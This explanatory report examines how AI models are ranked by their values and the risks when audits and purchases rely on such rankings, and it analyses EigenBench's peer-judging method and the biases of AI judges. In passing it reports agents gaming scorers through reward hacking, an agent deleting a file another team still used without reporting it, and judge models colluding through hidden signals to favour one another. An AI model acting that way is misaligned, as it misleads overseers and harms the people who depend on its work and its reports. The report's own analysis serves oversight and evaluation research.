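# Ranking AI models by their values: the risks when audits and purchases rely on the scores

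## What a value ranking is and how an audit or a purchase could use one

A value ranking orders AI models by how well their behaviour fits a stated set of values, which can be as broad as kindness or as narrow as never cheating on an assigned task. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots and "agents", which carry out work on a computer with little supervision. A ranking saves work for auditors, who check from outside the company whether a model behaves as its developer promises. It also saves work for buyers, including governments, who have to choose between several models, since few purchasing officers can assess the technical reports. But both groups can do damage by trusting a ranking that is wrong or that measures something other than what they suppose.

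Some researchers rank the values within a single model. In a note on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, a researcher who signs as Tim ranked 3,302 values within each of several models. He found, for instance, that respect for copyright ranked very high in Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not in Grok-4. Such a list describes one model's priorities but does not rank models against each other, so it is not the kind of value ranking that matters to a buyer.

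### Four ways to make one

- Experts can grade the companies that build the models. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, convenes a panel to do this twice a year, most recently for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).
- Testers can put every model through the same tasks and count the failures. The safety company behind Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes such counts, model by model.
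- People can vote. Arena, a company that began as a research project at Berkeley, ranks models by the votes of users who compare answers without knowing which model wrote them.
- The ranked models can judge one another, with nobody supplying right answers. Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, developed the leading method of this kind at Cornell University.

A judge here is a model or person that picks the better of two answers. Judges in EigenBench follow a constitution, which is a written list of criteria. The ranked models judge one another, and each model gets a peer-derived score based on those judgements.

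The AI Safety Index is a borderline value ranking because it grades the conduct of companies. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, which include whistleblower policies and positions on legislation as well as benchmark results. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in six domains. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0), OpenAI second with a C, and Mistral last with an F. Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, and the institute concedes that it has to assume their official reports are truthful. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds an important caution for buyers, that the scores do not certify how safely any individual model performs.

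Gray Swan's tracker, launched on 1 December 2026, covers 17 benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) and has 78 model reports. One benchmark counts how often agents cheat by "reward hacking", which means tricking the scorer into recording a success while leaving the assigned work undone or badly done. It uses 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, and also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

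The order of the models changes with the test. Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported on 2 December that open models, whose weights anyone can download, fared worst. But on the cheating test, the four open models cheated in 16.6 to 44.1 per cent of runs, and two closed models cheated more often than any of them. So a contract clause that requires "a high safety ranking" has no definite meaning unless it specifies the benchmark.

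Counting failures also requires agreement on what a failure is. The testing firm Artificial Analysis built the safety index in *Toward a safer future* (2026) around harms that nearly everyone condemns. It deliberately left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the correct response in those areas is a matter of judgement. A public body might most want to know a model's leanings in those same areas. Chang and colleagues designed EigenBench for traits of this sort, on which reasonable judges may disagree. That is much of its appeal, but it also means there is no answer key for catching mistakes.

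### Relative ranks and absolute thresholds

Suppose five models fail a safety test 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 per cent of the time, and a year later every rate has doubled. The ranking is unchanged, so a buyer who always takes the top model buys the same one as before. If the buyer's service handles 100,000 requests like those in the test each year, its annual failures rise from 8,000 to 16,000.

An absolute threshold is a fixed standard that a model passes or fails regardless of how the other models do. With a limit of 10 per cent, three of the five models pass in the first year and none in the second, so the buyer learns that no model on the market is acceptable. If every rate had halved instead, the bottom model would fail 6 per cent of the time, less often than the leader did a year earlier, but a rule that admits only the top three would still exclude it.

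The panel for the AI Safety Index grades against absolute standards, so all nine companies could in principle fail. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, but it still ranks second, so someone who reads only the ranking would miss the decline. Peer-derived scores don't come with absolute grades. The judges only compare one answer with another, so if all the models in the group grow less kind at the same pace, the comparisons may well come out the same as before.

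A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the models are or how uncertain their scores are. In Gray Swan's cheating test, Claude Opus 5.5 has a rate of 4.1 per cent, with a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. That interval covers almost the whole gap between GPT-6.2 Sol (1.1 per cent) and Google's Gemini 4 Neon (8.0 per cent), so the model's exact place among its neighbours means little, although it is clearly ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash.

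Thresholds are hard to use everywhere because someone has to choose each number and defend it. For failure rates on dangerous requests, that is hard but possible. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published in July 2026 by the research organisation FAR.AI, launched a ranking of models' safeguards together with a minimum standard. The standard consists entirely of defences that some developers already run in production, which makes it hard for other developers to call it unreasonable. However, a standard set this way shows what is feasible, not necessarily what is enough. Nobody has a comparable number for kindness or fairness. People use ranks instead partly because ranks let them avoid arguing about where the line should be.

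### Average behaviour and rare, severe failures

Chang and colleagues say their score summarises average-case alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour fits the constitution across many ordinary scenarios. They contrast this with worst-case alignment, which concerns rare but catastrophic failures and behaviour under deliberate attack. They argue that both matter, but that the average case is relatively neglected even though it will shape what happens when many AI agents deal with one another.

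An auditor has to distinguish a model's average behaviour from its worst behaviour. One model might be curt in one conversation out of 20, while another is courteous in all but one in 100,000, when it deletes a customer's records. Almost any average would rank the second model higher. A test with 1,000 scenarios has about a 1 per cent chance of including a deletion, but a service with a million conversations a year would have about ten a year on average. A simple failure rate also counts every failure equally, however much damage it does. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and filed no report, which would count the same as any other cheat.

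Averages can mislead even when failures are common. In December 2026 Arena released a separate list, based on tests rather than votes, of how 15 open models respond to dangerous requests when they act as agents. *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), gives the figures. Arena's staff took 735 requests from real conversations, covering cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy, and ran each one five times on every model in an isolated environment. On average the models complied in about 15 per cent of runs, but they complied at least once in five runs for 28.8 per cent of the requests. For the weakest model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the two figures were 44.2 and 68.3 per cent.

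If every run were an independent draw with the same 44.2 per cent chance of compliance, the model would comply at least once in five tries on about 95 per cent of requests. The real figure is well below that, so the failures cluster, with some requests nearly always getting through and others nearly never. An attacker who finds a request that nearly always works can use it again and again, and an auditor cannot identify those requests from the average.

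An average across subjects can also hide a low grade in the one a reader cares about most. Anthropic ranks first overall in the AI Safety Index, with a B+ for sharing information but a D+ for existential safety, the domain that covers plans for controlling systems at least as capable as humans.

The title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, still gives a reason to take averages seriously. If everyday cheating and serious misconduct have a common cause, an easy test for the first is evidence about the second. That seems plausible as a reason to investigate a model with a bad average, but it is a weaker reason to trust one with a good average, since a rare failure may have some other cause.

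### Four uses in oversight

The most modest use of a value ranking is as evidence in an audit. When a developer claims that its model follows a published constitution, the auditor can cite a high rank in support. If the rank is wrongly high, the auditor will probably spend the available hours elsewhere, and the fault will remain in the deployed model until it hurts someone. The error can also mislead people who rely on the audit report, since they may never look at the ranking behind it. A wrongly low rank does less harm, mostly wasting some of the auditor's time and justifiably annoying the developer.

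A buyer might instead set a minimum rank for bidders, admitting only models in the top five. A small scoring error near the cutoff can then decide who may bid. A model wrongly ranked sixth is excluded, however good its price, and the public body loses a bidder that might have served it better. An error in the other direction admits a model that should have been excluded. A model can also drop from fifth to sixth without changing, because a new one entered above it. Some scoring methods even allow rank reversal, in which two models change places because a third entered or left, though neither of the two changed.

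A wrong rank does less harm when it is a weighted factor. Suppose price carries 60 points out of 100 and the value ranking 10, with two points lost for each place below first. An error of two places then shifts a bid's score by four points. If the cheapest bid earns all 60 price points and the others earn proportionally less, four points offset a price about 7 per cent above the cheapest, so the buyer could overpay by about $700,000 on a $10 million contract. A tie-breaker may do even less harm in a single purchase, since it decides only between bids that are otherwise equal. But if hundreds of agencies break ties with the same list, the same model wins every time, and a flaw in that model turns up in hundreds of offices at once.

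The fourth use of a ranking is to choose which model may monitor or grade other models. It gets less attention than the other uses and may be the most dangerous. AI models already do this work routinely. In Arena's test of dangerous requests, for example, other models did the scoring. Suppose that ten agents together attempt 1,000 harmful actions in a year. A monitor that misses 5 per cent lets 50 through and one that misses 20 per cent lets 200 through, across all ten agents, and the records show no sign of them. Choosing a monitor by its value rank also assumes that a well-behaved model is a good judge of behaviour. Chang and colleagues build that assumption into their method but doubt that it holds for every value. They write that kind models are probably better at judging kindness, but plainspoken models may be no better at judging plainspokenness.

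### Three terms, and where to look for precedents

In an issuer-pays arrangement, the rated party pays the rater. This gives the rater an incentive to keep its customers happy, and only its reputation or a regulator counters that incentive.

Gaming a score means raising it without improving what it is supposed to measure. A developer could do this by training a model on the test questions, so Gray Swan keeps its questions private.

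Herding means that raters, or people who use ratings, copy one another or share the same errors, so many opinions provide only as much information as a few. The AI Safety Index is a mild case. Its staff chose companies partly from Arena's leaderboard, so its experts may also miss a developer that Arena's voters overlook.

Value rankings are too new to have a long record of failure, but credit ratings and university league tables have one and are similar in relevant ways. Each reduces a quality that outsiders can hardly observe to a grade or a rank. Investors, regulators, students and university boards act on the result, so the rated institutions have money at stake and good reason to study the method. Some grades, such as the Future of Life Institute's for AI companies, are meant to create reputational pressure. Credit rating is also the standard example of issuer-pays rating, where the rated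 party pays the rater. Some league tables ask university leaders to score one another's institutions, much as models score one another in a peer-derived ranking.

Investors can eventually compare old credit ratings with what happened, because a borrower either repays or defaults. Value rankings are closer to university league tables in this respect. No event settles which university was better, and for most of the requirements in a constitution, no event settles which model meets them better.

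## EigenBench: a ranking made by models that judge one another

No event can show which of two models is kinder, so Chang and colleagues have the models judge one another. They presented this method, EigenBench, at ICLR 2026, one of the main machine-learning conferences. It takes a group of N models, a constitution and a set of scenarios, which are prompts that give a model room to show its character, and it produces one number per model. Because nobody has to grade the answers by hand, a researcher can apply it to a new set of values within days.

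### From a scenario to a verdict

Most of the scenarios come from AskReddit, a forum where people post open questions. Two models answer the same question. A judge then reads the constitution and both answers, reflects on each answer separately in writing, and picks the one that fits the constitution better or declares a tie. At the conference, Chang and colleagues showed an example where the question was how humans will become extinct. DeepSeek v3 joked that people would trip over their own shoelaces on the way to the apocalypse, while Grok 4 replied that extinction isn't inevitable. Claude 4 Sonnet, judging on compassion and goodwill, preferred Grok 4's answer.

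The answering models are never shown the constitution or told that their answers will be compared, and the judge isn't told which models wrote them. This keeps a judge from favouring a model by name, but the answers still carry each model's style, and experiments on AI judges suggest that style matters. The sampling rule also allows a judge to be given its own answer to assess.

Judges also tend to favour an answer because of its position, so each judge sees every pair in both orders. If it picks the same position both times, the verdict becomes a tie. Chang and colleagues measured this bias in five small models. GPT 4.1 Nano favoured the first answer regardless of content in 42 per cent of pairs when it judged directly, and in 24 per cent when it wrote reflections beforehand. Across the five judges, about a fifth of pairs remained inconsistent even with reflections. The tie rule prevents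 position from helping any model, but it discards the inconsistent verdicts.

### From verdicts to trust

The next step is a statistical fit. The Bradley-Terry-Davidson model is a standard way to turn wins, losses and ties into strengths. Write s_ij for the strength of model j in the eyes of judge i. The chance that judge i prefers j's answer to k's is then

P(j beats k) = s_ij / (s_ij + s_ik + λ_i √(s_ij s_ik)),

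and the chance of a tie is the same fraction with λ_i √(s_ij s_ik) on top. The number λ_i reflects how readily judge i declares ties. If the two strengths are 4 and 1 and λ_i is 1, the judge prefers the stronger model 57 per cent of the time and the weaker one 14 per cent, with ties in the remaining 29 per cent.

Chang and colleagues calculate each strength from two matching lists of numbers instead of fitting it separately. Each judge has a short list, its "lens", for how much weight it puts on different aspects of the constitution, and each model has a "disposition" for how strongly it shows those aspects. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the logarithm of the strength. Because each judge has its own lens, two judges can read the same constitution differently. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku judged kindness while playing 20 historical figures, and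 the lenses spread out along a line from the secular (Feynman, Lenin) to the religious (Pope Francis), a kind of disagreement that a single kindness score averages over.

From the strengths they compute the trust matrix T. Row i holds judge i's trust in every model, itself included, and each row adds up to 1:

T_ij = (s_ij + ½ λ_i Σ_k≠j √(s_ij s_ik)) / (the same expression summed over all models).

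The formula for T_ij gives the probability that judge i would choose model j's answer as the best if it saw answers from all N models at once and broke any ties at random.

### From trust to a score

Averaging each column of T would give every judge an equal say. EigenBench instead weights each judge by that judge's own score:

t_j = Σ_i t_i T_ij, or in matrix form t = tT.

The scores t appear on both sides of the equation, but a computer can solve it by repetition. It starts with equal scores, uses them as weights to calculate new ones, and repeats the calculation with the new scores until they barely change. If every judge gives every model some trust, a theorem in linear algebra guarantees exactly one solution with scores that add up to 1. Google's original method for ranking web pages works on the same principle, since a link from an important page counts for more than a link from an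 obscure one. EigenBench uses an algorithm called EigenTrust, which began as a way to rate the users of file-sharing networks.

Chang and colleagues also describe the result as a rotating judgeship. The current judge picks the best answer to a question, and the model that wrote it becomes the next judge, applying its own standards. In the long run, t_j is the share of the time that model j is the judge.

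The last step only changes the scale:

Elo = 1500 + 400 log10(N t).

A model with an equal share of the trust, 1/N for N models, scores 1500, and a model with ten times another's trust scores 400 points higher. The trust always adds up to 1, so the scores only measure how the models compare with one another.

### Three models, then four

Here is a made-up example with three models, where each row shows how one judge distributes its trust.

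| Judge | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The first pass weights the models equally, so its scores are the column averages, 0.367 for A, 0.300 for B and 0.333 for C. The second pass comes within 0.001 of the final scores, which are 0.370 for A, 0.296 for B and 0.333 for C. On the Elo scale, these become 1518, 1480 and 1500. A ranks first, and C ranks second mainly because it gives itself a high score.

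Now C's developer enters a second model, D, with the same habits and the same taste in answers.

| Judge | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C | Trust in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

C and D now hold 60 per cent of the trust between them. C rises from 1500 to 1532 and A falls from 1518 to 1470, so C now ranks above A. This rank reversal happens even though neither model's answers have changed. With equal shares, two of the four models would hold 50 per cent of the trust. C and D favour each other's answers, which raises their combined share to 55 per cent under a plain average. The weighting adds another five points because the trust they gain makes their own votes count for more.

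A's rating of B relative to itself also shifts slightly between the two tables, as it might when someone refits the data. The reversal doesn't depend on that shift. C would still outscore A, 1523 to 1488, if A, B and C kept exactly their old proportions, each gave D the same share as it gave C, and D voted like C.

A developer could produce the effect in this example unintentionally, by releasing a large model and a small one trained on similar data. A buyer who always takes the top model would then switch from A to C or D.

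### Does a better model judge better?

The weighting rests on the premise that a model whose behaviour fits the constitution better is also better at judging whether other models' behaviour does. The authors call this premise the "key insight" in their conference slides, but in a footnote to the paper they express doubt about it for traits such as plainspokenness.

Part of the inspiration for EigenBench came from a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wanted to define a moral person without assuming the answer. *Scott Aaronson on Google, Breaking Circularity and Eigenmorality* quotes his suggestion that moral people are those who cooperate with other moral people and refuse to cooperate with immoral ones. Everyone starts with equal moral credit, and repeated updates separate the moral from the immoral. However, a large gang whose members help only each other could also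 pass this test.

*Notes on EigenBench*, a LessWrong post by a reader, gives a different reason for doubt. An excessively compliant judge may rate other models as more compliant than they are because it guesses that whoever asked wants a high rating. A sophisticated judge with ordinary manners might spot excessive compliance easily. The post calls part of this speculation, but the general point that recognising a quality takes skill as well as having it seems right.

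The premise looks weakest for constitutions that describe something bad. *Side Effects of Character Training*, a 2026 paper that applies EigenBench to models with deliberately altered personalities, includes a "misalignment" constitution that rewards quiet harm. The paper warns that the most misaligned models may not be good judges of anything, since they may ignore the judging instructions, and suggests using a plain average in such cases.

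In practice, the judges' weights differ fairly little. Gemini 2.5 Pro led the published kindness ranking of eight models with a score of 1551 and Llama 4 Maverick came last with 1435, so Gemini's judgments counted about twice as much as Llama's. Which models are in the group probably matters more than how the formula weights them.

*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) drops the premise. It uses the verdicts to estimate how well each judge distinguishes stronger models from weaker ones, and gives less weight to judges that do this poorly, whatever their own rank. But it assumes that the judges' errors are independent after accounting for the quality of the ranked models and each judge's ability to tell them apart. It leaves shared biases among similar judges to future work, so it would still count C and D as two independent judges.

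### Seven people as a check

To see whether the models' verdicts resemble human ones, Chang and colleagues asked seven people, some of whom co-wrote the paper, to judge answers for kindness. Each person judged about 50 scenarios on eight criteria, giving about 400 verdicts. The researchers then computed a separate list of trust scores for each person and each model, and measured the distance between two lists by adding up the differences. The distance can range from 0, for identical lists, to 2.

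The average distance was 0.3133 between two people and 0.3130 between a person and a model. Chang and colleagues conclude that models match human judgements about as closely as humans match each other's.

The first figure is too low because the printed formula averages over all 49 pairings of the seven people, including seven that pair a person with themself at a distance of zero. Without those seven, the average is about 0.366. The models are then closer to people than people are to one another, which seems to strengthen the paper's case, but noise could produce the same pattern. Each person's list is rough because it is based on 400 verdicts, while each model's list probably rests on several thousand. Noise could therefore add more to the distance between two people, where both lists are rough, than to the distance between a person and a model.

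The distance of 0.31 between a typical person and a typical model is not small. By the same measure, the published kindness scores are only about 0.19 away from a list that gives all eight models equal trust. The people also read the criteria so differently that their lenses roughly cancelled out, and they declared ties much more readily than the models did. An auditor could cite this test as evidence that the models' judgements of kindness aren't alien to people. But it is weak evidence that the ranking matches what the public thinks, and it doesn't cover the other two constitutions in the main experiment, on conservatism and deep ecology.

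Two further checks are more encouraging. The first used a version of the small model Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had trained to be loving. On the constitution for that trait, the original scored 1426, the lowest of six models, and the trained version scored 1573, so the method can detect a large, deliberate change in character. The second check showed that the ranking doesn't just repeat the models' ratings of themselves. Grok 4 gave itself full marks for kindness but came sixth of eight, while Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest marks and came third.

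### A test with known answers

Chang and colleagues also tested the method on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology that have right answers. Fifteen models answered the questions and then judged one another's choices without a constitution or the answer key. The researchers compared the resulting ranking with the models' known accuracy.

The two orders differ by 12 swaps of neighbours, which gives a Kendall tau of about 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A random order would come that close about once in 200,000 tries. This is evidence that a group of models can pool partial knowledge into a sensible ranking.

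But the errors are concentrated at the top. Grok 3 Mini, the most accurate model at 84.0 per cent, placed third. Qwen3 Next 80B placed first with 72.9 per cent, and a larger Qwen model placed second. Kimi K2 had the third-best accuracy but placed eighth, one place below Llama 4 Scout, which was 19 percentage points less accurate. Eleven of the 12 wrongly ordered pairs are among the nine most accurate models, and tau for those nine is only about 0.39. The ranking would therefore help a buyer avoid the worst models but not find the best.

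GPQA is also a favourable case for the premise. A model that knows more chemistry will usually be better at both giving and recognising good answers, because both tasks use the same knowledge. It is only a guess that a kinder model is also better at recognising kindness. Chang and colleagues also do not compare the GPQA result with a plain average, so the result can't show whether the weighting helped.

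### How the prompt changes the score

Companies usually deploy a model with a system prompt, a standing instruction that sets its role and tone. Chang and colleagues tested five models with five such prompts each (neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate). The prompt accounted for 79 per cent of the variance in the 25 kindness scores, and the model for 21 per cent.

EigenBench interprets the 21 per cent as a sign that models have dispositions that persist across prompts, which is fair. The 79 per cent attributed to prompts is more useful to a buyer, because a public body that picks the top-ranked model and gives it a businesslike prompt may get less kind responses than the bottom-ranked model would give with a warmer prompt. The 79 per cent depends on the choice of prompts, and a less varied set would presumably account for less. It also includes cases where a prompt affects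 one model more than another, so it overstates the effect of the prompt alone.

Training can have a larger effect than the choice between stock models. *Side Effects of Character Training* tested three trained personalities with each of three prompts. Of the variance that training and prompt together explained, training accounted for 78.5 per cent and the prompt for 21.5 per cent. The split varied a lot. A model trained to be loving stayed loving under nearly any prompt, whereas a loving prompt undid most of the effect of training a model to be misaligned. An auditor would therefore want to test the model with the prompt that the buyer will use.

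### Other scenarios and other company

The wording of the constitution seems to matter little. Five models each wrote a constitution for conservatism from the same ten principles by the American writer Russell Kirk. Scores had a standard deviation of at most 16 points across the five versions, and models did not appear to score higher under the constitutions they had written.

The choice of scenarios matters more. On AskReddit questions, GPT 4.1 came third of five for kindness, with a score of 1478. It came last on the other two sets, scoring 1433 on moral dilemmas about AI and 1403 on opening messages from conversations between volunteers and chatbots. Grok 4 rose from fourth on the AskReddit questions to second on the opening messages, a gain of 91 points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro led on all three sets. Someone who wanted a particular model to do well could choose scenarios that favor it, without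 changing any verdicts.

Chang and colleagues also varied the group of models. They ranked four models for kindness, then repeated the ranking with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 4 Sonnet, or both added. They held the original four models' total trust fixed when converting trust to Elo, so that scores could be compared across the groups.

| Model | Original four | With Haiku | With Sonnet | With both |
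|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1564 | 1565 | 1575 | 1574 |
| Grok 4 | 1501 | 1499 | 1486 | 1478 |
| GPT 4.1 | 1482 | 1484 | 1477 | 1487 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 1424 | 1423 | 1428 | 1428 |

EigenBench describes its scores as relatively stable, and no model's score moves by more than 23 points. But Grok 4 leads GPT 4.1 by 19 points in the original group and trails it by nine when Sonnet and Haiku are both added. If a contract admitted the top three models, Grok 4 would take third place with only Sonnet added, but GPT 4.1 would take it if Haiku were added too, even though Haiku itself comes last.

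The table has no confidence intervals, and chance may explain part of a swing this small, but the bidder would still be excluded. The evidence on models from the same family is mixed. Sonnet gained 13 points when Haiku joined, but Haiku lost 7 when Sonnet joined.

In a run with 37 models and 140,000 comparisons, Chang and colleagues found that quadrupling the data roughly halves the random noise in the scores. By their fitted curve, two random halves of that data would give scores only about 0.03 apart. Narrow intervals of this kind reflect how precisely the researchers have measured the judges' collective opinion. If all the judges mistake a gushing tone for kindness, more comparisons will not correct the error.

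### Collusion

Chang and colleagues also tested what happens when some judges are insincere. They named the test after the "greenbeard" gene in biology, which gives its carriers a visible mark and makes them help others who have it. In the AI version, colluding models put a hidden signal in their answers and favour any answer that contains it, which defeats the rule that judges don't know whose answers they are reading. The researchers started with three honest participants and added up to five colluders.

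The colluders' scores rose quickly as their number grew. The three honest participants' scores barely moved relative to one another, even when the colluders were a majority. However, the researchers held the honest group's average fixed in the plot, so it would not show a fall shared by all three. The colluders also did not always follow the instruction to favour their own side. Chang and colleagues expect that, with a more forceful instruction, the colluders would dominate the ranking once they became a majority.

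Research on file-sharing networks supports this. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues (2007) report that EigenTrust resists several kinds of malicious coalition but performs poorly against one that combines two types of member. The organiser of a value ranking would need a rule on how many models each developer may enter, because a developer's influence grows with its number of entries even without collusion.

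### Giving people a fixed share of the trust

One remedy is already in the paper's appendix. Human judges can take part without being candidates, and the organiser reserves a fixed share p of the trust for them. If h is the list of trust scores from the human panel, the equation becomes

t = (1 − p) tT + p h.

In the rotating judgeship, this means that with probability p the current judge steps aside and the people choose the next one.

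In the example of the four invented models, suppose a human panel gives A 0.35, B 0.25, and C and D 0.20 each. With p at 25 per cent, the combined share of C and D falls from 60 to 52 per cent. A then scores 1508 and C 1507, so A leads again. With p at 50 per cent, the combined share of C and D falls to about 47 per cent.

The human share also limits collusion. The panel gives 60 per cent of its trust to A and B, so with p at 25 per cent those two keep at least 15 per cent of the total however the models vote, and C and D together can never exceed 85 per cent. That is a weak limit, and an organiser seriously worried about collusion would need a much larger p, which would take more human work.

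Chang and colleagues tried this with six models and two people, over a range of shares. The scores from the models alone generally fell between those of the two people. This is mildly reassuring about the models, but it also means the result depends on which person gets the larger share. Cotronei, Giuffrè and colleagues (2024) similarly complain that EigenTrust itself rewards participants whom someone has declared trustworthy in advance and penalises the rest. In a value ranking, somebody has to choose the panel and defend the choice. I still expect a fixed human share to be among the more useful safeguards, because it adds information that doesn't come from the models.

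### Later uses, and the age of the results

*Side Effects of Character Training* is the most substantial later use of the method. It scored 11 versions of a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, each trained towards a different trait, on all 11 traits. Training towards a trait raised a model's score for it by 156 points on average. Training towards any trait other than goodness also lowered the goodness score, even when the model was trained to be loving.

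Oddly, the model trained to be sarcastic gained 140 points on the misalignment constitution, more than the 115 gained by the model trained to be misaligned. Sarcasm training may make a model more harmful, or the judges may have mistaken a nasty tone for bad intent. Twelve of the 15 judges were versions of the same small model, which makes a shared misreading more likely. The paper includes an example of a judge confusing its criteria. Its constitution rewarded harm, but the judge first found that a scrupulous answer fitted the criteria for "ethical and responsible" behaviour, then found no match on the actual criteria. Somebody would have to read the answers to know which explanation is right.

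ValueArena (2026), a public leaderboard, runs a version of EigenBench with two changes. It splits part of the trust evenly among all judges, which reduces any concentration but adds no outside information. It also includes the same three older models in every run and sets their average score to 1500. A decline across all newer models could then show up as falling scores, which the original scale would hide. This works only while the providers keep those older versions available. The adjustment also adds the same number of points to every model in a run, so it cannot undo a rank reversal. ValueArena's own caveats include the central one, that systematic agreement across the judges still shows up as "truth".

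Developers have since replaced the models in the published rankings. The main experiment covered Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT 4.1 and others of their generation, and the newest models in the 37-model run are GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. None of the tables includes GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. A buyer today would have to commission a new run, with new models as both candidates and judges, and the old validation results would not automatically apply to it.

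## Experiments on AI judges: favouritism and shared errors

If 15 models agree that one answer is kinder than another, they may have reached that view separately or learned it from similar text and training. Experiments since 2025 suggest that a panel of this size can provide about as much information as two independent judges. Judges also tend to favour answers that resemble their own, which moves particular models up a ranking.

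### Preference for a judge's own answers

Researchers reported as early as 2023 that AI judges seemed to favour their own answers. Much of the early work could not separate favouritism from merit, since a good model's answers may deserve high marks. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used human ratings to tell the two apart. Nine models answered 596 prompts and then rated all the answers for qualities such as helpfulness and completeness. Three trained people also rated each answer. The researchers estimated how many extra points each judge gave its own answers, compared with other models' answers that people rated equally good. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers extra points, two weaker Claude models gave theirs almost none, and Llama 3 8B marked its own down.

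Other experiments show a similar spread. On a standard set of hard prompts, *UDA* (2025) compared judges' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings and found differences from −38 to +90 per cent. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which covers medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. One judge, a Qwen model, had its answers ranked first in fewer than 1 per cent of judgements, yet it placed them higher than the rest of the panel did. An auditor who only counted how often each judge ranked itself first would have missed this. The judges favoured their own answers even when the names were hidden, which suggests they were responding more to the kind of answer than to the model's name.

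When AI judges overrate their own answers by different amounts, the ranking favours the models that do so most. An equal bias across all judges would change the ranking little. EigenBench lets judges assess their own answers, and its models differed widely in how they rated themselves for kindness.

### Preference for relatives

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favour models from their own family (a large and a small Llama, for example, are in the same family). The study used four families of open models and 194 prompts. Each family's judge compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, which gave 9,312 verdicts. No judge assessed its own answers.

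Each judge scored its own family's answers higher than the other three judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points and by 6.7 on average. This bias is easy to miss without that comparison. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7 per cent of the wins, counting a tie as half a win, which looks impartial on its own, but the other three judges gave the same answers only 42.1 per cent.

That is enough to reorder close competitors. The median gap between neighbours in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated leaderboard, was 1.09 points. Awuni and colleagues also found that the choice of judges changed 18.5 per cent of pairwise outcomes, compared with a panel that balanced the families.

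Familiarity seems to be part of the cause. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it reads, and text from models in a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to that judge as text from other models. Adjusting for this reduced the family effect by 61 per cent, although Awuni and colleagues don't treat that as proof that familiarity causes the effect.

Favouritism doesn't appear in every model family. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that Gemma and Llama judges favoured their relatives by 3.8 and 2.6 per cent, but a Qwen judge was 2.8 per cent harsher on its relative than the other judges were. An organiser therefore can't correct for favouritism by subtracting a standard amount from every score.

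### Preference for models trained on a judge's outputs

Developers often train one model on answers written by another. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the model that wrote the answers later favours its "student". The researchers trained separate copies of two small models, from Mistral and Qwen, on answers that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B had written to 30,000 prompts. The three larger models then judged the students against one another.

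Li and colleagues' leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of both judges' win rates for that student. If each judge chose its own student 64 per cent of the time and the rival judge chose that student 36 per cent of the time, the score would be 28 per cent. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6 per cent with the Mistral students and 27.9 per cent with the Qwen students. For GPT-4o and Llama, the scores were close to zero (−0.1 and 1.7 per cent), so the effect depends heavily on which judges are paired.

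The bias was especially strong on subjective questions, and the judges had trouble recognising their students' answers. Both findings matter for value rankings. An organiser can see when two models share a brand, but usually can't tell whether one learned from the other's outputs, because most developers don't disclose their training data.

### The same code under different names

A small experiment in 2026 tested whether changing only the named author of a piece of code can change an AI judge's verdict. Three open models reviewed 63 pieces of Python code, each in a correct and a faulty version, and chose whether to merge the code into a project or test it first. The same code was labelled as the work of different models.

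Labelling the code "Claude Opus 4.6" raised the probability that Qwen3.6-27B would merge it from about one in eight to almost one in three. Qwen was less likely to merge code labelled with its own family's names than with other models' names. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was less likely to merge code whenever the label named anyone. Among model families, it was most likely to merge code labelled as OpenAI's and least likely to merge code labelled as Google's Gemma. Gemma names changed 34 of its 126 decisions from merging to testing. None of the three judges consistently favoured models from its own country.

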